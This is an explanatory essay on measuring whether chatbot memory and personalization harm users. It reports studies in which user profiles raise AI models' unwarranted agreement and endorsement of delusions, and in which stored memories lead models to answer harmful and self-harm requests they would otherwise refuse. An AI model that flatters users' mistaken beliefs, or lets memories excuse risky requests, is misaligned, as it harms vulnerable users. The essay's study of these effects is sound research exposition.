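Suppose that attaching Owen's file makes a model more agreeable. The model may be adapting to what the file says about him. But any file makes the prompt longer and marks the conversation as one with a familiar customer, and either change could alter the reply. If a researcher attaches a marathon runner's file to Owen's message instead, the extra text is still there but no longer fits him. The total effect then splits into two parts:

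(Owen's file − no file) = (runner's file − no file) + (Owen's file − runner's file)

The first bracket on the right is the effect of having any file. The second is the effect of having this user's own file, and only that effect is adaptation to this user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran this comparison on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each from a particular invented user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement from the model, and counted only agreement with claims that deserved a challenge. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so nearly all of the increase came from the profile matching the user. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o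 Mini.

Long histories also changed the rate. About 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) of unrelated science, maths and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversations of the same length, with no profile, raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different person. Some of what looks like adaptation to a user may therefore be a reaction to personal talk in general. Adding the profile directly before the message raised the rate by 6.97 points, but by only 3.87 when the unrelated questions came in between.

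Without a control like this, researchers can mistake an effect of context length for an effect of personalization. Jain and colleagues included a partial control, using random conversations from a stock dataset cut to the length of each student's history. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The students' own conversations raised it no further in GPT 4.1 Mini, but by 3 points more in Gemini and 10 more in Llama. Memory profiles had much larger effects, but the study had no similar control for them, because no model received another student's profile.

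Pulipaka and colleagues did swap memories between users, for 50 questions of each type. The swap cut sycophancy failure rates from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. In this test, as in Bhattacharjee's, the researchers had written the message and the right file to go together, so "the right file" means one that is relevant to the user's question. That is a fair model of Owen's problem, since a saved line about neighbours has an obvious connection to a noise in the wall and one about marathon training has none.

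### Memories that excuse a risky request

Memory can also change which requests a model helps with. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call intent legitimation, in which harmless facts about a user lead the model to infer a harmless purpose behind a harmful request. In their example, an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips interprets a request as a question about campfires, when it would otherwise refuse it.

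The researchers sent identical harmful requests to five models, with and without memories of ordinary life such as hobbies, work and plans, using five different memory systems. The rate of harmful replies rose in every combination of model and memory system, by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the same model without memory. The smallest relative increase was from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. On self-harm requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied harmfully 1% of the time without memory and between 20% and 40% of the time with it.

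Guo and colleagues tested which memories have this effect by adding harmless conversations on one theme at a time, such as depression, loneliness or money trouble. In GPT-4o, harmful replies increased mainly for requests related to the added theme, and stayed level or fell for other requests. As with the stranger's file, how well the memories fit mattered more than how many there were. This is worrying because a careless answer about self-harm is most dangerous for people whose files record many low moods.

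Adapting to the user can also make a chatbot safer. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers conditioned a chatbot's replies on a score for delusion-related language in the user's messages, which substantially weakened the delusion-related pattern in the conversation that followed. An app that treated Owen's file as a warning would have responded differently to him than to the runner, and probably better.

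### Warmth, challenge and repeated pushback

Personal information can make a model's advice warmer while also making it more likely to question the user's view of the problem. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of a user and had another model judge each reply against one written without the description. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized reply half the time. On 250 requests for personal advice, it picked the personalized reply as more emotionally validating 65.8% of the time, but as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 26.8% of the time.

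In debates, where the model had taken a side and the user commented on it, the personalized replies were more open to the user's opinion 70.4% of the time. A check with one model, Qwen3 235B, found no such effect from neutral text, but a few demographic facts produced it. Studies of personalization can therefore reach different conclusions depending on what they measure.

Kelley and Riedl also tested whether a model would keep its position through ten rounds of argument. One copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position and another attacked it. Giving the defender a description of its opponent did not significantly raise the rate at which it abandoned its position. The rate did rise when the attacker based its rebuttals on invented personal experience. Because this changed the messages as well as the information about their sender, the result is evidence that personal arguments sway a model, but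 it is of little use for judging the effect of memory. It also suggests that the feedback loop could work without any stored file, since a user who has learned to argue from his own life may get more agreement that way.

### The counterfactual bots on YouTube

Most of these experiments stop after one reply, and in the longer ones a machine also plays the user, so they can't provide the comparison Owen's sister wants, which is between two whole springs. Researchers who studied YouTube had a similar problem. People who watch extreme political videos get recommendations partly because of what they have watched, and they watch partly because of what YouTube recommends, so researchers can't tell from viewing records whether the viewer or YouTube is mainly responsible.

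Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the effect of users' choices from that of the recommender. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a large US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos as the person, in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule instead, choosing the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

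Because the histories were identical up to the split, any systematic difference after it came from what the bots did next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video for partisanship and defined the part due to the user's preference as

preference = (score on the user's path) − (score on the algorithm's path)

Under all three rules, the recommender alone led on average to less partisan viewing than the real people had chosen. The difference was largest for the people who watched the most far-right videos. Someone who saw only these people's viewing histories could easily have blamed the algorithm for content they would have sought out anyway.

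A second experiment measured how long a far-right viewing history kept affecting recommendations after bots switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting the old history within about 30 videos, but the homepage took longer. A chatbot company could similarly test how long a deleted memory keeps affecting replies, since information about Owen's neighbours might remain in a background summary after an engineer had removed the original line.

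### Branching a conversation

A chatbot version would start from a copy of everything the model received up to a given message: the system prompt, the memory file and the current conversation. Suppose an engineer at Owen's company has his permission to do this for the evening in March when he mentioned the noise. She makes four copies and sends his exact message to each one 100 times. Graders who don't know which copy a reply came from then count how many replies blame the neighbours. The results below are invented.

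| Branch | Replies blaming the neighbours, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same model, Owen's memory | 60 |
| Same model, memory off | 8 |
| Same model, a runner's memory | 10 |
| Another model, Owen's memory | 25 |

Owen's memory file adds 52 such replies, of which 2 come from having any file and 50 from having his in particular. Replacing the model and keeping the memory would remove 35. These counts overlap because some replies need both this model and this file. The company can see from the table that replacing the model would help, but switching memory off would help more.

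An engineer who replays a conversation to test a chatbot has to be careful about which one she picks. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. These stretches were selected because the original replies were bad, and 86.2% of those replies met the criteria for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. When gpt-4o answered the same messages again, only 50.3% of the new replies met the criteria, even though gpt-4o had written most of the originals. Some of the originals came from other or unidentified models, but we should expect much of the drop simply from choosing unusually bad replies and then generating new ones.

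The newer gpt-5.4 scored 15.6%, an improvement of 71 percentage points over the transcripts and 35 over gpt-4o's second attempt. Only the comparison with the second attempt treats both models alike. For the same reason, the engineer should compare her memory-off replies with fresh memory-on replies, not with the reply Owen happened to get.

Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model could see. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when they could see 350 more messages. The researchers didn't try adding 350 messages from another user's conversation, so the test can't separate the effect of the user's own history from the effect of length.

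Switching memory off in March can't undo the effect of the replies Owen had already read, so a branch from March measures only what memory adds after that. A branch from January would measure more of memory's effect, but it would have to run longer to reach the breakdown in June, and the method has problems as soon as it needs a second message.

### The missing user

We can write the probability of a whole conversation as a product, with one pair of factors for each turn *t*:

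P(conversation) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) × u(qₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to and including the user's latest message, aₜ is the chatbot's reply and qₜ₊₁ is the user's next message. The policy, π, gives the probability of each reply. The other factor, *u*, gives the probability of each message this user might send in response. The company owns π and can run it as often as it likes, but nobody has a copy of *u* for Owen.

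The YouTube bots could play the next video in a person's recorded history because it made sense whatever the sidebar was showing. In a chat, a person's next message responds to the chatbot's last reply, so a recorded message may not fit if that reply changes. For example, if Owen's next recorded message is "so you think it's them too?", it makes no sense after a reply about old pipes.

Moore and colleagues avoid the difficulty by returning to the original transcript at every turn. The new model answers each message and graders score its answer, but the next message follows the old model's reply. This keeps every user message real, though the experiment can't show where the new model would have led the conversation. A model whose early answers would have calmed users down gets no credit for the later messages those answers would have prevented.

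The alternative is to have a second model play the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 such conversations with nine chatbots and simulated users who had, for instance, symptoms of psychosis, mania or depression. Concerning behaviour by the chatbots increased as the conversations went on and was more common than with simulated healthy users. Clinicians rated only 1% of a sample of exchanges as clearly artificial. But unlike Owen, the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, as their instructions required, and a conversation could end as soon as it did.

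Even without such instructions, a simulator may write a convincing message that Owen would not have sent. Told about the pipes, he might have felt relieved, or argued, or closed the app and rung his sister. A simulator trained on his chats would have little evidence of how he responds to disagreement, because the app so rarely disagreed with him. Errors also accumulate. A simulator with a 95% chance of staying faithful to him at each message would have only a 36% chance of staying faithful for twenty messages (0.95²⁰). *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people working on a task with an AI assistant, reports that fully simulated conversations differed from the human ones, and that the study went back to replaying single human messages.

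### From the reply to the harm

The single-reply experiments establish one causal step. When researchers change only the information a model has about a user, many models reply differently, and the tests with strangers' files show that much of the difference is specific to the user. The effect varies widely in size and is close to zero for a few models.

These tests don't show whether a changed reply leads to harm. Every outcome above is a score that a judge, usually another model, gave to a piece of text. Seven more unwarranted agreements per hundred messages might lead to many extra hospital admissions or to none, and finding out requires trials with people. Owen's sister could use a branching test to prove that the saved line changed the reply about the noise, but not that a reply about pipes would have kept him well.

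Because chatbots reply differently to different users, the effects of those replies are harder to study outside the laboratory. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the same chatbots behaved worse towards simulated users with psychosis or mania than towards those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91% right with no user profile, 80% with the profile of a privileged user and 77% with that of a disadvantaged one. If real products behave like this, people who were already likely to fare badly also get worse replies, and this confounding makes it hard to tell from chat logs whether the replies caused harm.

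## Surveys and usage records: what matching similar users can fix

Surveys can measure how people are doing, which tests on models can't. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Their well-being score averaged each person's answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of participants.

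People whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship reported lower well-being than people with other main reasons. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to compare people who were alike in how intensively they used chatbots, how long they had been on the platform, and their age, gender and relationship status. The coefficient for companionship was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association also appeared when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from people's descriptions of their favourite chatbot, or from chats that some of them donated. When they identified it from people's main reason for use, the association was stronger among intensive users and among people who disclosed more about themselves. In the survey answers, however, intensive use in itself was associated with higher well-being.

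Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the stronger association among intensive users. Heavy use may get people into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of other people, or people with low well-being may both seek companionship and use chatbots more. They surveyed participants only once, and they state that they cannot establish causality because of reverse causation and residual confounding.

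Their own results show one likely confounder. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship, and they also had lower well-being. The regression that produced the −0.48 doesn't control for the size of this social network. In one that does, the coefficient is −0.22. The second regression also leaves out intensity of use, so friends and relatives may not account for the whole change, but the estimate clearly depends a lot on which variables the researcher controls for.

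Holding more variables constant does not always improve an estimate. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*. Usage did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. If heavy use turns into problematic use, and problematic use makes people lonely, then holding problematic use constant hides part of the effect of usage. The direction of the association also varies between surveys. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the lonely.

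### People who donate their chats

Survey answers don't record what the chatbot wrote, so Zhang and colleagues also offered participants $20 for their chat histories. About a fifth of them, 237 people, accepted. They had to install a browser extension, but they could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. The donated chats therefore come from people who chose both to use the app and to share their data.

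The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares donors with everyone else. In its regression, people were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the platform for longer or disclosed more to chatbots, and less likely if they had higher well-being or used chatbots more intensively. The supplement's text contradicts the regression table by describing donors as the more intensive users, so it is unclear whether more intensive users were more or less likely to donate.

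Selection like this can create an association where none exists. Suppose an app has 400 users, half of whom use it for companionship, and half of each group is unhappy. Suppose also that 40% of the unhappy companionship users donate their chats, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Users | Unhappy users | Donors | Unhappy donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
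| Other purposes | 200 | 100 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |

A researcher who had only the donated chats would conclude that companionship goes with unhappiness, although the two groups of users are equally unhappy.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, in which one equation predicts who donates, a second estimates well-being, and the unexplained parts of the two can be correlated. Their donation equation includes tenure, gender, age and relationship status, but omits disclosure, intensity and well-being, all of which predicted donation in the supplement's comparison. A Heckman model can allow for missing traits, but it does so most reliably when it includes something that affects donation but not well-being, such as a randomly varied payment. Here every variable in the donation equation also appears in the well-being equation, so the correction depends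 on an assumption about how the unexplained parts are distributed.

A company's complete logs would avoid this second selection because nobody has to volunteer, but they would still cover only people who chose the app.

### Following the same people for a year

Repeated surveys might show whether loneliness comes before chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they surveyed participants four times, four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, for instance for companionship or advice on life decisions.

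People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use affects people's feelings of isolation more than their self-image, which changes slowly.

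Researchers usually analyse surveys of this kind with a cross-lagged model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 studies of two-way relationships, in which such models made up more than 90% of those used. With L for loneliness, U for chatbot use and *t* for the survey, the model has two equations:

Lₜ = a + b·Lₜ₋₁ + c·Uₜ₋₁ + error

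Uₜ = a′ + b′·Uₜ₋₁ + c′·Lₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficient *c* describes whether, among people equally lonely in the last survey, those who were using chatbots more at that time are lonelier now. The coefficient *c′* describes whether, among people who were using chatbots equally in the last survey, those who were lonelier at that time use them more now. To interpret *c* as a causal effect, we have to assume that nothing else influenced both a person's earlier use and their later loneliness. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* (Mund, Johnson and Nestler, 2021) lists this assumption among the reasons researchers have come to question the model.

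Stable differences between people can easily violate the assumption. For example, a shy man may be lonely and use chatbots heavily in every survey. A random-intercept model accounts for such differences by estimating each person's usual loneliness and chatbot use, and analysing only departures from those levels. Researchers can then test whether people become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. Usami illustrates the distinction with exercise: people who exercise routinely have fewer heart attacks than others, but a bout of intense exercise can bring one on. The choice of model can change the conclusion. In data on 4,671 adolescents, Usami found that the two versions gave cross-lagged estimates with different signs for the relationship between smoking and seeing people smoke in films.

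Subtracting each person's usual level doesn't help with confounders that change. Owen might lose his job in February, become lonelier, and fill his free days with the app. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that random-intercept models cannot account for such confounders, and *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* warns that a lasting state that affects both measures tends to produce a spurious effect. Changing confounders could have a large influence on mental health because much of it isn't stable. Among children in Tokyo whom Usami studied, stable differences between them accounted for about a quarter of the variation in depressive symptoms at age 10, compared with three quarters of the variation in body mass index.

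The time between surveys also matters. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. Problematic internet use and loneliness rose together within a survey, but neither predicted the other after 6 or 12 months. If a chatbot's feedback loop works over days, surveys four months apart will mostly show loneliness and use rising together, not which rose first.

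Measurement error could also produce Folk and Dunn's pattern, even if chatbots had no effect. They measured emotional isolation with a single question, which gives noisy answers. Among people who gave the same answer, the heavier chatbot users may already have been more isolated, and they would tend to report this four months later. With a broader and more stable measure, which misses less of this difference, the apparent effect of chatbot use was no longer significant. The results fit both this explanation and Dunn's, which may still be right.

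### Matching Replika users with similar people

Matching compares users of a product with non-users, or with users of another product, who have similar measured traits. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* to study posts on Reddit, where many people discuss Replika.

Yuan and colleagues searched the largest Replika forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and found 3,451. They counted each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start of treatment, and collected everything the person posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after. They built three comparison groups from people who posted about general assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or in two forums unrelated to AI. People in the last group had no start date, so Yuan and colleagues assigned them dates with a similar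 distribution.

Almost nobody has an exact match on hundreds of traits. The usual way round this is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with traits X belongs to the treated group:

e(X) = P(Replika user | X)

Yuan and colleagues estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of becoming a Replika user, from how often they posted, their 500 most common words, the psychological categories of their vocabulary, and how often their posts sounded depressed, anxious, stressed, suicidal, lonely or grieving. If these measures captured everything relevant, who became a Replika user would be effectively random among people with the same score.

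They divided the scores into 100 equal bands and compared people only within a band. They dropped people with extreme scores and bands with fewer than five people from either group, which left 70 bands and 1,984 Replika users. The largest difference on any measured trait fell from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23, just under their limit of 0.25.

They then calculated a difference-in-differences:

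(users after − users before) − (matches after − matches before)

This removes constant differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones. If Replika users are always lonelier than their matches by the same amount, that amount appears in both years and cancels out.

Posts that a text classifier labelled as lonely were 63% to 106% more common among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and posts labelled as suicidal were 28% to 52% more common. The difference-in-differences estimates were also positive and statistically significant against all three groups, ranging from 0.44% to 0.58% for loneliness. These appear to be percentage points of a user's posts, which would mean about one extra lonely post in every 200. More favourably, Replika users' language became more focused on other people. Anxious language was 20% less common than among matched voice-assistant users, but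 it rose relative to the other two groups.

To read these numbers as effects of Replika, we have to assume no unmeasured confounding beyond the constant differences that cancel out. Yuan and colleagues could match people only on what they had written on Reddit. If Owen never mentions his divorce there, he can't be deliberately matched with another divorced man. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that life events and changes in people's offline relationships may have influenced the results.

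Matching also requires overlap, meaning that users have comparable non-users. A man whose posts indicate that he will almost certainly use Replika has no counterpart in the other groups. Leaving him out makes the comparison fairer, but the result no longer applies to people like him, who may be most at risk. Even within a band, the matches may be poor because people with the same score can have quite different traits, as *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* warns.

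Difference-in-differences also requires parallel trends, meaning that without Replika, the users' average would have changed by the same amount as their matches' average. This can't be observed directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Yuan and colleagues inspected smoothed curves for the year before and saw no systematic divergence.

### A bad month before signing up

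People may turn to a companion app because something has just gone wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app has no effect on loneliness, and that future users and their matches both usually score 10 on a loneliness scale. In the month before they sign up, the future users go through a breakup or a bereavement, and their score jumps to 16. It stays there for six more months and then returns to 10.

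| | Average, year before | Average, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users | 10.5 | 13 | +2.5 |
| Matched non-users | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The app seems to raise loneliness by 2.5 points. The matching also looks good, because the groups differ by only half a point over the year before. If the researcher instead used the last month before sign-up as her baseline, the users' loneliness would fall from 16 to 13, and the same useless app would seem to lower loneliness by 3 points. Economists call this kind of pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after an economist who noticed that people's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a job-training programme.

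Yuan and colleagues' inspection is a weak check for this problem because a smoothed curve covering a whole year can flatten out one bad month. Weekly averages for the last two or three months would be more informative. Researchers could also match people on those weeks, comparing a newly bereaved user with a newly bereaved non-user. This works only if the two would have recovered at the same rate without the app, and they might not have, since the person who looks for a companion app may be the one who has nobody to call.

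The start date in the Reddit study is also a problem because it marks a first post, not a first conversation. Some people had probably used Replika for months before they posted, and others may have posted before they used it. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post by a lonely person who is losing friends and wonders whether Replika could help and is worth the cost. If that person later wrote about "my Replika", the analysis would count the earlier post as loneliness after treatment. Replika also distressed many users by removing its erotic role-play feature, and anyone who joined a forum to complain would appear to have started using the app that day.

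By definition, no post in the Replika forums can come before the start date, and people go to those forums partly to talk about loneliness. Unless researchers exclude these posts from the outcome, some of the increase in lonely language will reflect a change in where people post.

### When distress is both a result and a cause

To estimate the effect of signing up for an app, a researcher should adjust for what people were like beforehand, but not for anything that happened afterwards. Adjusting only for those earlier differences isn't enough to estimate the effect of months of agreeable replies, or of five hours' use a day, because both change in response to the user.

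In Owen's feedback loop, earlier replies cause suspicion, which then affects later replies and raises his chance of breaking down in June. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes the general problem that an earlier outcome can both mediate the effect of past treatment and confound the effect of the next treatment.

Suppose an app assigns each user agreeable or challenging replies at random for a month, and then chooses again for a second month. All the numbers here are invented. After the first month, 60% of users who got agreeable replies are suspicious, compared with 20% of those who got challenging replies. In the second month, the app gives agreeable replies to 80% of the suspicious users and 20% of the calm ones. The table shows the risk of a later breakdown.

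| | Challenging replies in month 2 | Agreeable replies in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm after month 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Suspicious after month 1 | 10% | 12% |

Among users who got agreeable replies in both months, 10.9% broke down, compared with 2.5% of those who got challenging replies in both. This difference of 8.4 percentage points overstates the effect of the replies, because suspicious people were already at higher risk and were more likely to get agreeable replies in the second month.

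A researcher might therefore compare only people who were equally suspicious after the first month. Each row of the table then gives a difference of 2 points, which is too small. Agreeable replies in the first month cause harm by making people suspicious, and comparing equally suspicious people leaves that harm out of the estimate.

Holding suspicion constant can also introduce a new bias, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose some users are more resilient than others, but nobody measured this. Users who stayed calm through a month of the app agreeing with them are probably more resilient than those who stayed calm while it challenged them. Comparing these two groups of calm users would then make agreement look safer than it is.

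James Robins of Harvard University developed a family of techniques for this problem, called g-methods. One of them, the g-formula, gives the risk if everybody received replies *a₁* in the first month and *a₂* in the second:

Risk(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(l | a₁) × P(breakdown | a₁, l, a₂)

Here *l* is a person's state after the first month, and the sum runs over calm and suspicious. The calculation doesn't hold suspicion fixed. It uses the amount of suspicion that the first month's replies would produce:

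Agreeable throughout: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.8%

Challenging throughout: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The effect is 5.2 points, which lies between the two wrong answers.

Another g-method gives the same result by weighting people. A suspicious user had an 80% chance of agreeable replies in the second month, so one who got them counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and one who got challenging replies counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The researcher weights calm users in the same way. In the weighted data, suspicion no longer predicts replies, so she can compare the groups without holding suspicion constant.

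Medical researchers developed these methods for treatments that doctors adjust over time. In an example from *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, a patient's count of CD4 immune cells predicts both whether doctors prescribe the HIV drug zidovudine and how long the patient survives. Earlier doses of the drug also affect the count. *Estimating the causal effect of a time-varying treatment on time-to-event* (Lok, Gill and colleagues, 2003) reviews a third g-method, structural nested models, for treatments repeatedly adapted to a patient's changing condition. A chatbot with memory adapts to its user in much the same way.

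G-methods can't adjust for what nobody recorded. The documentation for *gfoRmula*, a software package that applies the g-formula, lists among its untestable assumptions that researchers have measured enough to adjust for confounding. If the treatment changes over time, researchers need these measurements at each change.

### Too few people with the same history

A chatbot company would have two advantages over a medical researcher in using these methods. If it keeps a complete record of the model's input, that record contains everything that influences the next reply, apart from chance. It can also find out how likely each reply was by running the model again on the same record, whereas a medical researcher has to estimate how likely a doctor was to prescribe a drug. Because replies are drawn at random, two users with the same history can get different ones purely by chance, as in a small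 randomized experiment.

But g-methods also need overlap at every step, and overlap shrinks quickly in long conversations. Suppose suspicious users stay suspicious and have a 20% chance of getting a challenging reply each time. Only about 3 in 10,000 would get five challenging replies in a row (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Each would get a weight of 3,125, so with 10,000 such users the estimate would depend on the outcomes of about three people. Almost certainly none of them would get twenty in a row. And if the app always agrees with a user whose file includes the claim that his neighbours record his calls, its logs contain no information about how such a user fares when it disagrees.

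This calculation is optimistic because it puts every reply into one of two categories and assumes that suspicious users are interchangeable. Real histories are nearly unique, so researchers would have to group them, perhaps by a weekly suspicion score, and grouping can reintroduce confounding. Two users might have the same score even though one thinks his boss dislikes him and the other thinks his neighbours have tapped his phone.

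Asking about a smaller change also helps preserve overlap. Suppose the company asks what would happen if the app challenged suspicious users 30% of the time instead of 20%. A challenging reply would get a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and an agreeable one 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Multiplied over a conversation, these weights become extreme far more slowly than weights of 5, and the company could plausibly make such a change.

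### How wrong could the answer be?

A researcher who can't rule out a hidden confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be. Suppose users have R times the risk of non-users after matching, with R greater than 1. The E-value is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

A hidden trait that explained the whole difference would have to be about E times as common among users as among non-users and also multiply the risk of harm by about E. If one of these factors is smaller, the other has to be larger. When users have three times the risk of non-users, E is 5.4.

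Yuan and colleagues report no sensitivity analysis, but we can do a rough one. A 63% increase in lonely posts corresponds to a ratio of 1.63 and an E-value of about 2.6. This means that an event not visible in Reddit posts could explain the whole increase if it was 2.6 times as common among new Replika posters as among their matches and made people write 2.6 times as many lonely posts. A recent breakup could quite plausibly meet both conditions.

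For delusions, the hidden trait could have a much stronger effect. Suppose early signs of psychosis multiply the risk of a full delusion by 20, and 1% of non-users have them. If about 4% of an app's users had them when they signed up, they would have about a 50% higher risk as a group than non-users, even if the app were harmless. Clinicians might miss signs this early, and researchers working from chat logs would be even more likely to.

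Researchers can also fall back on bounds, which give the full range of answers compatible with the data and a few stated assumptions. In the earlier example, 300 of an app's 10,000 users develop a delusion, compared with 1% of non-users. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all 10,000 users could have become ill without the app. The app may therefore have raised the total by up to 300 cases or lowered it by as many as 9,700.

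The lower end is absurd, and modest assumptions can remove it. If the people who chose the app were at least as prone to delusions as non-users, then at least 100 of them would have become ill anyway, and the app added at most 200 cases. That assumption seems reasonable for a companion app, because Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close ties are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. If the app also didn't reduce the total number of illnesses, it added between 0 and 200 cases. A survey of ten million users would leave the range proportionally just as wide, because it still wouldn't show what would have happened to these people without the app.

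## Instrumental variables: using rollouts, removals and bans

Matching and g-methods can't adjust for unmeasured confounders, but an instrumental variable can get around this problem. It shifts chatbot use, is unrelated to users' vulnerability, and affects the outcome only through that use. A coin flip qualifies, and a business decision might too. For example, if a company launches a feature in one region six months before another because its servers there were ready first, users' loneliness didn't determine who got the feature early.

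### A feature that reaches one region first

Suppose an app launches a memory feature in its eastern region in January and in its western region in July. (All numbers are invented.) By June, 60% of eastern users have the feature switched on, as do 10% of western users, who got it early by registering with an eastern address. Over the six months, 1.60% of eastern users and 1.50% of western users come to harm. The table shows one set of facts that could explain these figures.

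| Kind of user | Share of each region | Harm rate, East | Harm rate, West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses memory in either region | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Uses memory only if the app offers it | 50% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Never uses memory | 40% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.60% | 1.50% |

A researcher can't sort people into the first three rows, because she can't tell which eastern users would have faked an address if they had lived in the West. She can see who uses memory and who comes to harm, but comparing memory users with everyone else would mislead her. In the West, 5.0% of memory users come to harm, compared with 1.1% of everyone else. In the East, the figures are 2.0% and 1.0%. Much of either gap could come from self-selection, since people who will fake an address to get a memory feature are unusual.

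So she ignores who chose what and compares whole regions. If the regions contain the same mix of people, the only users whose behaviour differs between them are the 50% who use memory when the app offers it. Among 100,000 people in each region, the East has 100 more cases of harm, and all of them must come from these 50,000 people:

effect = (1.60% − 1.50%) / (60% − 10%) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 percentage points

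In general, with Z for the instrument (1 in the early region, 0 in the late one), U for use and Y for harm, the estimate is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[U | Z = 1] − E[U | Z = 0])

The numerator is an intention-to-treat effect, and the division scales it up to give the effect on the people whose use changed. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17.1% of them used it, and the estimated effects of using it were about five times the effects of having access.

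Economists call the result a local average treatment effect, because it applies only to people whose use the instrument changes. In the example, memory adds 0.20 points for people who use it only when the app offers it. The people in the top row use memory wherever they live, so the comparison can't show how much of their 5.0% harm rate memory causes, which could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

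This gap is serious, because Owen, who read reviews to find a good listener, could well have faked an address. But if the company is deciding whether to launch the feature elsewhere, the estimate covers the right people, since a launch wouldn't change what the others do.

### What has to be true

The calculation requires four conditions. The researcher can confirm only one of them from the data, relevance, which means that the launch changed use by a reasonable amount. If the launch had raised use from 10% to only 12%, the researcher would divide by 0.02, and an unrelated difference of 0.05 points between the regions would produce an error of 2.5 points.

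Independence requires the regions to be alike in everything else that affects harm. A factory closure in the East would violate this assumption, and a difference-in-differences analysis wouldn't correct for it if the factory closed during the same six months.

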